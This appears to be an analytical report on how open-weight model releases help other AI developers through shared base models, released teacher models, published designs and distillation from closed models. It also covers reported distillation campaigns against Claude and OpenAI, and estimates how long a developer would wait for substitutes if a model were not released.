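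Xiaomi's method for merging specialists is a better example of a developer experimenting on someone else's model, because Xiaomi tested it on a Qwen model and also used it in its own, much larger MiMo-V2-Flash. It isn't clear whether the test came before that use, so it may have confirmed the method rather than helped develop it.

### Results that held for Qwen but not for other models

Experiments on a shared model can also mislead researchers. In 2025, one group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that the model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

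Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and also attributed Qwen's gain to contaminated data. It adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably lowered Qwen's score before the random-reward training, so part of the gain may have come from adapting to the format.

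Another explanation is that RL programs limit how much each update can change the model, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well on mathematics problems. Some researchers think this effect is too weak to explain the gains, and point out that random rewards have also helped some other strong models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, because none of its datasets appear in the sources that Alibaba lists. This argument depends on how reliable Alibaba's list is, and it doesn't rule out that Qwen had seen the test problems.

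*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's earlier training matters. It compared two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of training. Because both were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, the difference in their results must have come from the models themselves.

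A new RL method that works on Qwen may therefore not help a developer with a different base model. Research on released models still speeds up the search for methods, but some findings are false leads, and developers have to spend compute repeating the experiments on other models. Researchers can investigate such problems more easily when the training data is also public. *K2-V2* gives this as a reason for publishing its data, and suggests that unseen differences in pretraining explain why RL results vary so much between studies.

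### Copying in both directions

Epoch AI argues in its April 2026 essay that followers can use published designs to catch up, but leaders can also use them to stay ahead. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up only if a new method helps that developer more than the leader. If both gain equally, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. Some methods save more compute at larger scale, which favours the leader.

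As a rough calculation, suppose that both developers' compute grows fourfold each year. A tenfold gap then equals log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months, by the conversion given earlier. Suppose also that someone publishes a design that cuts the compute needed by a third, a multiplier of 1.5. If both developers use it, both reach each capability level about three and a half months earlier, and the gap is still 20 months. If only the follower uses it, the gap shrinks to a little over 16 months.

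It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth, because closed developers rarely publish their designs. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can run, notes that Meta's Llama 4 uses a mixture of experts, as V3 does, but Meta could have taken that idea from much older research. Epoch AI has mostly indirect evidence that leading developers copy from others, such as that large companies still follow the academic literature. Leading developers can certainly use DeepSeek's designs, and it would be surprising if they ignored a proven way to save compute, but outsiders don't know how much they have gained.

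Followers can also reproduce methods that the leaders keep secret. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its weights or training method. By December, DeepSeek had an internal version of R1 good enough to write training examples for V3, and it released R1 in January 2025. By May, Anthropic, Google, ByteDance and Alibaba also had reasoning models, according to Zhao and colleagues. Epoch AI's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement to reproduce the method.

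So publishing o1's method would probably have saved DeepSeek no more than three or four months. DeepSeek was unusually well prepared, having published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, and a less experienced developer might have saved much more. Alibaba was also quick, releasing a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024, less than three months after OpenAI announced o1. The later Alibaba and ByteDance models that Zhao and colleagues list are weak evidence of how long it takes to copy a secret method, because both companies could study R1 for months before releasing them. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put the followers further behind than the dates suggest.

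Knowing that something is possible seems to have helped these developers a great deal, even without instructions for doing it. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology. Academics knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Their system scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

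Adopting a fully published design can take just as long. Moonshot published Kimi K2 seven months after DeepSeek released V3, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 came 20 months after V3. These dates don't show when either company began work. Both companies also had to pretrain an entire model, whereas DeepSeek already had a suitable base for R1. Even with DeepSeek's published design, SK Telecom planned for about 70 days of pretraining on 512 chips.

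## How much recent models owed to released teachers

A developer that pretrains a model from scratch may still start post-training with answers generated by another company's model. Several large models from 2025 and 2026 were trained this way.

Some developers disclose that they used a released teacher, usually in a sentence or two. Measuring how much the teacher contributed is much harder, because a developer would have to post-train the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Few would pay to do this with a trillion-parameter model, so the evidence for large models is mostly indirect.

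### Inkling's small seed and long RL run

Thinking Machines Lab announced its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The announcement post, *Inkling* (2026), describes a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active per token. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from several open-weight models, but the company names only Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It says this stage took a small fraction of the compute and that most went to reinforcement learning.

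The RL stage used more than 30 million attempts, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Each time the number of attempts doubled, the model's average score on a set of reasoning tests rose by roughly the same amount.

A rough calculation supports the claim that the SFT stage was small. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts. Suppose Inkling's was that size and that its examples were as long as the RL attempts. An RL attempt costs about 4/3 as much as an SFT example, because the model also has to generate the text. Then:

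SFT share = 1 million ÷ (1 million + 4/3 × 30 million) = 2.4%

If the company trained on the SFT data three times, the share would be about 7%. These are shares of post-training compute only, so the share of Inkling's total compute would be smaller.

The table compares Inkling with Kimi K2.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The scores, in percent, come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

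| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 29.7 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | 97.1 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| Using tools (MCP Atlas) | 76.0 | 64.0 | 44.7 |
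| Following instructions (IFBench) | 79.8 | 70.2 | 81.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9 | 36.9 | 32.4 |

Inkling beats Kimi K2.5 on 16 of the 19 ability tests for which the model card gives both scores. It is about level with its teacher on exam questions and well ahead on most tasks that require many steps or tools. Imitating K2.5 could not have produced that lead, so most of it probably came from the RL, from Inkling's own pretraining or from its other teachers. Thinking Machines Lab chose the tests and ran some of them in its own software, which weakens the comparison. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed Inkling above every other American open-weight model at launch. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, it scored 41 on the firm's general index, compared with 38 for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 24 for gpt-oss-120b.

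The evidence that Inkling had a released teacher is strong, because the company volunteered this information and had no reason to invent it. The company's formal documents are much less informative. In its template for describing training data, the European Union asks developers which models on the market generated any synthetic data. Thinking Machines Lab answers "internal models and third party models" in its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) and names none. A reader with only that form would not know about Kimi K2.5, so a developer's failure to name a teacher is poor evidence that it had none.

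Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests using Inkling as a teacher for smaller models, with a method that matches the two models' probabilities even when their tokenizers differ. Some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 could then reach a third generation of models, even if their developers never used K2.5.

### What Nvidia and Meta have disclosed

Nvidia discloses that it trained its Nemotron line on data from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. As with Inkling, this is good evidence that Nvidia used released teachers, but it doesn't show how much they improved the models. Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten teachers through the merging method described earlier, so outside text was only part of its training. Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia could both download the same released models, yet Inkling scored 31 points higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra at using tools, so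 access to good teachers evidently didn't determine the result.

The first evidence about Meta came from a December 2025 Bloomberg article, *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in describing plans for a model code-named Avocado. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, Bloomberg also reported that the team was training Avocado with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

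Meta launched Avocado in April 2026 as Muse Spark, a closed model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) confirms the code name and says the team built the model over nine months. At the launch, a Meta spokesperson said the company uses distillation "to learn from openly available AI models and improve our own", according to Quartz (2026). The spokesperson didn't name any of those models or mention Muse Spark, but the statement makes the report that Meta used outside teachers much more believable.

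It is less certain which models were the teachers. Quartz lists Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google. Durán gives the same list in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team* and credits it to Bloomberg, so the later articles add little independent confirmation. None of this reporting indicates whether Meta used the models for a few thousand examples or for a large part of post-training.

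According to The Next Web (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that his team "rebuilt our AI stack from scratch". He was describing new infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines. The team could still have used outside teachers, because a new data pipeline can include text from other companies' models.

Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, so it could have afforded to do without released teachers. If it used them, it was probably to save time. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a series of smaller open-weight models that, according to Fortune (2026), it had distilled from Muse Spark. If Bloomberg's report is right, other open-weight models helped to train Muse Spark and so contributed indirectly to Glimmer.

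### Microsoft's model without an outside teacher

Microsoft avoided outside teachers when training MAI-Thinking-1, which it introduced in June 2026. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code in the later stages. Microsoft used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected.

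The model then learned to reason through RL alone. It attempted problems, wrote out its reasoning and received rewards for correct answers or working code, without first seeing examples of how to reason. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that this could work. Microsoft AI trained three specialists this way, over thousands of steps: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that post-training used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and 160,000 programming questions. Microsoft then merged the specialists into one model through SFT and finished with another round of RL.

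MAI-Thinking-1 therefore did learn from teacher models, but Microsoft had trained them itself. In *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, Bouchard similarly calls the claim narrower than it sounds.

Inkling came out a month later and is close to MAI-Thinking-1 in size, which allows a rough comparison. Scores are percentages, and each company reported its own.

| | MAI-Thinking-1 | Inkling |
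|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 962 billion | 975 billion |
| Active per token | 35 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens before post-training | 33.6 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Outside teachers | None, according to Microsoft | Kimi K2.5 and others |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | 54.3 |

The scores differ by less than three points on both tests. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so Microsoft used about 37% less compute than Thinking Machines Lab before post-training. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (99.8%). A developer can evidently train a strong reasoning model without an outside teacher.

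The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much a teacher helps. Inkling also handles images and audio, the companies had different data and staff, and they may have done very different amounts of RL. With K2.5's answers, Microsoft might have reached the same scores sooner, or used more of its RL to improve on them. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) concedes that inherited ability is "faster to acquire", which deserves some weight because the company was advertising a model built without it.

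Microsoft's main argument for the slower method is that a model that imitates another is harder to steer and handles new situations less well. Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, finds this plausible but says that Microsoft asserts the benefit in the technical report more than it measures it. Inkling is some evidence against the idea that imitation makes a model unsuitable for long RL, since it started by training on a teacher's answers and kept improving over 30 million attempts. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for its choice, because it sells the model to companies that want to know where the training data came from.

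It is also hard to be sure that MAI-Thinking-1 was never trained on another model's reasoning. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, is moderately sceptical, because such text is now all over the internet. The web pages in Microsoft's training data ran up to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Microsoft filtered out AI-generated text and excluded all of Hugging Face's site, where people share many datasets of model-written answers. That must have removed a lot of this text, but no filter catches everything. It is easier to believe that Microsoft didn't deliberately distil from other companies' models than that MAI-Thinking-1 had no exposure to their reasoning.

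Even this model, which avoided teachers, benefited from open releases in other ways. Microsoft AI used a small Qwen model to find documents with nearly the same meaning, so that it could discard most of the copies. It took its pattern of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3, and a way to make experts use fewer computing resources from Nvidia. It also compared a standard penalty for uneven use of experts with the approach in DeepSeek's V3, which needs no penalty. The two did about equally well as long as the program counted each expert's use across the whole batch of training data.

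### What a seed can save

A small SFT stage can matter more than its compute suggests. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. When the model has a chance *p* of solving a question and makes *n* attempts, the chance of getting a mixture of right and wrong answers is:

useful share = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*ⁿ

The table gives this share for 16 attempts at each question, along with the average number of attempts needed to find one correct solution, which is 1 ÷ *p*.

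| Chance of solving the question | Share of questions that teach something | Attempts per correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 5% | 56% | 20 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 6 |

The last row uses R1-Zero's starting score on AIME. A base model that strong hardly needs a teacher for school mathematics, because RL can learn from nearly every question from the start. (The useful share would be lower in practice, because some questions are much harder than others.) This probably helps explain how DeepSeek and Microsoft managed without teachers in subjects where they had strong base models and answers that a program could check.

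A teacher could save far more on tasks that the base model almost never completes. If the teacher's examples raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, the model would learn from 35 times as many questions at the start of RL. This advantage shrinks as training goes on, because a model without a teacher also improves once it has found enough solutions. The later part of training therefore takes about as long with or without a teacher.

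Developers have other ways to get started. Millidge describes one in which the model attempts each problem many times, the developer trains it on the correct solutions, and the cycle repeats. He says this works well but wastes some compute. The waste grows with the difficulty of the task. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, collecting 10,000 correct solutions takes about 200,000 attempts. At 0.1%, it takes 10 million, a third as many as in all of Inkling's RL. A developer can reduce the waste by starting with easier problems, but someone has to find or write them.

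### The dispute over how much teachers matter

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that distillation saves their rivals much time and money. They have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Their complaint concerns their own closed models, but if they are right about the savings, anyone could get the same savings from a released model of similar ability.

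Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks this overstates what teachers do. He argues that developers mainly use a teacher's answers to seed reasoning, either in SFT or in the later stages of pretraining. Afterward, he says, they still have to produce and filter more examples and run extensive RL before their model comes near the level of Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He also says that collecting good prompts is often the hardest part of SFT, and that a teacher's answers do not solve that problem.

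Lambert was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation was now happening during RL and becoming more important. Lambert argued that the strongest closed models are too expensive to use in this way and that using a model to grade attempts is messy. Cost is less of a problem with released models, since even a fairly small one can grade well and developers can run it on their own chips. Released models may therefore contribute to RL in a way that expensive closed ones do not, by scoring the new model's answers rather than giving it answers to copy.

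Millidge agrees that RL brings the large gains. He thinks developers rarely get stuck for lack of an initial signal. They struggle with finding varied tasks the model can't cheat on, with unreliable scoring programs, and with attempts produced by an outdated version of the model. A teacher's answers help with none of these. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Lambert builds open models and Millidge says Zyphra also prefers to learn from other models.

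The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Lambert and Millidge discuss how much of a model's final ability comes from the teacher, while the closed developers discuss how much time and money using one saves. A teacher could contribute only a small part of the final score and still save weeks of work at the start.

For large models with a long RL stage, the evidence favours Lambert and Millidge. Inkling went well beyond its one named teacher, and MAI-Thinking-1 came close to Inkling's scores with no outside teacher. The closed developers have a stronger case for small students, such as the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba distilled, but those results don't show that the same would hold for a student with a trillion parameters.

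Teachers have probably become less important over time. Lambert says that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, when SFT supplied much more of the improvement over the base model. He expects the decline to continue, except in subjects that are new to a developer. His example is CritPt, a test based on physics research, on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could start its own training with a leading model's solutions to such problems. This matches the calculation above, in which a teacher saves most on tasks that the base model almost never solves.

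### Why developers do not simply pick the strongest teacher

Developers often train better students with a weaker teacher, so a record-setting open-weight model may not speed up the next round of models. In the OpenThoughts project, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the stronger R1, and Olmo 3 used OpenThoughts' data in its own recipe. Lambert says both projects have since had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one.

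One reason is the capacity gap. Another is that changing teachers can mean retuning the later stages of training. Developers tune the several stages after SFT to suit a model that reasons in a particular way, and a new teacher may write longer answers or reason in a different style. The extra work can outweigh the benefit of better examples.

Most of the experiments behind this point used students with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. A trillion-parameter student might make better use of a very strong teacher, because the gap between them is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab chose a teacher roughly the size of Inkling, but it doesn't name the other teachers, so its choice doesn't show whether this is true.

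Released models also have the advantage that developers can see their full reasoning. Closed developers usually hide their models' reasoning and return only a summary or the final answer. Lambert says that examples without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and that developers who want it from a closed model have to get around the limits of its API. Anyone who runs Kimi K2.5 can read all of its reasoning. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from, which would let a weaker released model help later developers more than a stronger closed one.

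Developers could use people instead of any of these teacher models. Millidge points out that American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he describes as distilling from humans. He thinks Chinese developers could hire experts of the same quality at home but use models because they are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. If he is right, a developer without a teacher model would spend more money and time but could still make its model.

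## What developers would use if the model had not been released

A release speeds up the training of a later model only to the extent that it improves on the best substitute the developer could have used, whether as a teacher, a base model, a grader or a design. Commey (2026) argues similarly about misuse in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, saying that withholding a dangerous model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one.

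Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model but could have started from GLM-5 instead. Judged only by Cursor's test of programming knowledge, the release of Kimi K2.5 gave the company an advantage of only 4 points. The releases of GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave it none, since it used neither. But if nobody had released any of the three, Cursor would have had a much weaker base model or none at all. Adding up the effects of single releases therefore understates the effect of open-weight releases as a whole.

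The substitutes also depend on what the developer needs. A base model is the hardest to replace, because the only substitutes are other released weights, a private licence or the developer's own pretraining. A developer that needs a teacher to write answers can also use a closed model through an API or pay human experts. Almost any competent model can filter web pages, and a detailed technical report can replace a released design.

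### Closed models already serve as teachers

The strongest evidence comes from Chinese developers' own documents. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

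These projects were small, but the evidence comes from the researchers' own public descriptions rather than an accusation. The Shanghai project also shows that open and closed models can complement each other, since the university trained an open-weight model on a closed model's answers. Without released weights, it would have needed to pretrain a large model or pay a company to fine-tune a closed one.

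Evidence of much larger campaigns comes mainly from the American companies whose models are involved. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said the three wanted Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using tools. It also accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against rubrics, a task for which many developers use released models.

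Anthropic made larger accusations in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares the earlier figures for four developers with the September figures, which come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
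| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, over 11 times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in supervised fine-tuning for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and used Claude for research on model design and RL. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the same figure for Alibaba, but it relies on the same report.

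If the figures are right, the exchanges amount to a lot of training data. Writing in Interconnects about the February accusations, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. It is unknown how many of them Alibaba kept for training.

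Lambert also points out that an API gives a developer extra computing power, because the teacher runs on the provider's chips. For a Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips, a closed model may therefore be a more practical teacher than an open-weight model of the same ability.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that six Chinese developers made distillation the core of their strategy and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

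At least one of the agencies' claims can't be right as written. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the error is a reason to treat the details of their claims with caution.

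OpenAI's accusation is much smaller in scale. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to obtain its models' normally hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and notes that OpenAI called them "not necessarily successful". Even if every request had worked, they would have supplied under 2% of a typical SFT dataset of a million prompts. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

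The evidence makes it very likely that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of closed American models, a practice called distillation, and probable that some do so on a large scale. There is much less evidence on how far this has improved their models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official gave a measurement.

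### What happened when Claude became harder to distil

Events in autumn 2026 partly test whether developers switch teacher models when one becomes less available. On 12 October, Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It focused on reasoning because it considers this the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

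Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash that came out on 17 October. The report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to a Reuters summary in The Indian Express. None of the three companies immediately commented.

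These events are consistent with the developers replacing Claude with Astra, but they don't establish it. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, so the developers may have chosen it because it was new and strong. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch, without new defences forcing the switch. DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have used several closed models all along.

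Z.ai is a better example of a developer reacting to defences, although this account is also Anthropic's claim. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract skills from Fable, found it too well protected and turned to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. That suggests a developer that can't distil a well-protected model can still distil another, though possibly a weaker one.

It is also unclear how much the defences reduced useful training data. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured only the reasoning extracted on its own platform, and that the result doesn't show that distillers stopped using other providers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A 90% cut to Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would have left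 about 15 million, and a 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, both more than the million or so prompts in a typical SFT dataset.

Many strong open-weight models were available throughout the episode, so it doesn't directly test what would happen without open-weight releases. But if The Information's report is right, even the best of them weren't a full replacement for a frontier teacher, because Moonshot turned to Astra when it could have used its own Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models.

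Better defences against distillation would also make open-weight releases more valuable. If every closed developer protected its models' reasoning, open-weight models would be among the few remaining sources of visible reasoning. The three US agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A developer that downloads a model doesn't have to worry that the model's answers will get worse.

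### What the terms of use allow

Developers that obey AI companies' terms of use have fewer substitutes for an open-weight model. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, as The Straits Times reports. Distillation itself is legal, so the dispute is about breaches of these terms and whether some distillation campaigns amount to theft of intellectual property. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for campaigns that amount to such theft.

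According to Interconnects, academics and American developers of open models worried a great deal about the restrictions on API output in 2022 and 2023 but much less from 2024, and as of February 2026 no company had taken action against a small developer. The terms may therefore have deterred universities and small companies less than their wording suggests.

Some open-weight licences used to contain a similar ban. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited developers from using the models or their output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but developers who trained another model on Llama's output and distributed it had to put "Llama" at the start of its name. That condition was unattractive to a developer with its own brand. The Allen Institute remade Llama-written data with Qwen3, which shows that a restrictive licence can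 lead developers to use another released model.

OpenAI restricts training on the output of its closed models, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss under a licence that Commey describes as permissive. The US agencies still include gpt-oss-20b among the models they accuse Moonshot of distilling, alongside closed models such as GPT-5. Moonshot would not have needed fraudulent accounts to use gpt-oss-20b, since anyone can download it.

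Closed developers can also enforce their terms more easily, because they can close an account without going to court. An American company that openly trained a competing model on Claude's answers would risk losing access to Claude and perhaps being sued. That may be why Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia, which both disclosed using other companies' models as teachers, named open-weight ones. For developers like these, the best legal substitute for an open-weight teacher is usually another open-weight model, so open-weight releases probably help them more than they help developers that ignore closed models' terms.

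### In-house data and human experts

A large company may not need outside teacher models. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without one, and big Chinese technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. The blog Interconnected (not Interconnects) argued in mid-2026 that this data is why Anthropic's February report accused only independent developers of distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no parent company with a popular app or video site, so they used distillation to fill gaps in their data quickly.

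The September accusations weaken this argument. They named Alibaba as the largest distiller and also included Xiaomi, and both companies have plenty of data from their own businesses. Both seem to have found Claude useful, though that doesn't show they needed it. Data about what people buy or watch may do little to teach a model how to fix a complicated program.

Human experts are the other main source of worked examples, but Interconnected gives a less optimistic account than Millidge of whether Chinese developers could hire good ones. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers and reports that China has no real equivalent of the data suppliers Scale, Surge and Mercor. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because the quality was poor and unreliable. This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from a few conversations.

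The two accounts differ less about the long run. Interconnected expects suppliers to appear if developers want them, because the business is easy to enter and far simpler than building advanced chip-making machines. It therefore predicts that losing access to closed teachers would be only a "temporary setback" for the developers that rely on them. If that is right, the absence of a released teacher would also delay a developer by months rather than stop it, although Interconnected does not estimate how many.

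### How long a developer would have to wait

Commey offers a simple way to turn several possible substitutes into an expected delay. Suppose a developer has two independent routes to an adequate substitute, such as another company's release and its own research. The first arrives at an average rate of *a* per year and the second at a rate of *b*. With only the first route, the average wait would be 1 ÷ *a* years. With both, the chance that neither has arrived after *t* years is:

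e^(−*at*) × e^(−*bt*) = e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)

Adding up this chance over all future times gives the average wait for whichever comes first:

expected wait = 1 ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If the developer can use a released model at once, the release removes this delay. The table works through an example with invented yearly rates: 1 for succeeding through its own research, 2 for getting a comparable open-weight model from someone else, and 3 for getting what it needs from a closed model.

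| Available routes | Combined rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 1 | 12 months |
| Own research and another release | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 months |
| Both of these and a closed model | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 2 months |
| All three, with the closed route slowed by 90% | 1 + 2 + 0.3 = 3.3 | 3.6 months |

If all three routes were available, the release saved the developer only two months on average, though the developer might say it saved a year of research. If defences make the closed route ten times slower, the saving rises to 3.6 months (last row). But a 90% cut in harvested data might slow that route by much less than tenfold if the remaining data is enough to train on.

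The saving also shrinks with time, and can be large at first but very small a year later. With a combined rate of 3 per year, the chance that a developer still lacks a substitute is 22% after six months and 5% after a year.

Commey uses rates of 0.95 per year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders such as the maintainers of public software, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Commey describes both rates as illustrative assumptions, and they concern access to a dangerous capability, not the training of a new model. Neither these rates nor those in the table are evidence of how long followers wait.

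The model also leaves out the time it takes to use a release. Commey extends it with a fixed delay *ℓ*, during which the developer may find a usable substitute anyway. If *λ* is the combined rate of all the routes, the average saving becomes:

time saved = e^(−*λℓ*) ÷ *λ*

With a combined rate of 3 and a delay of three months (*ℓ* = 0.25), the saving falls from 4 months to 1.9. This reduction applies only if the wait for a substitute already includes the time needed to put the substitute to use. If the developer would need the same three months after obtaining either model, the delay cancels out and the release still saves 4 months.

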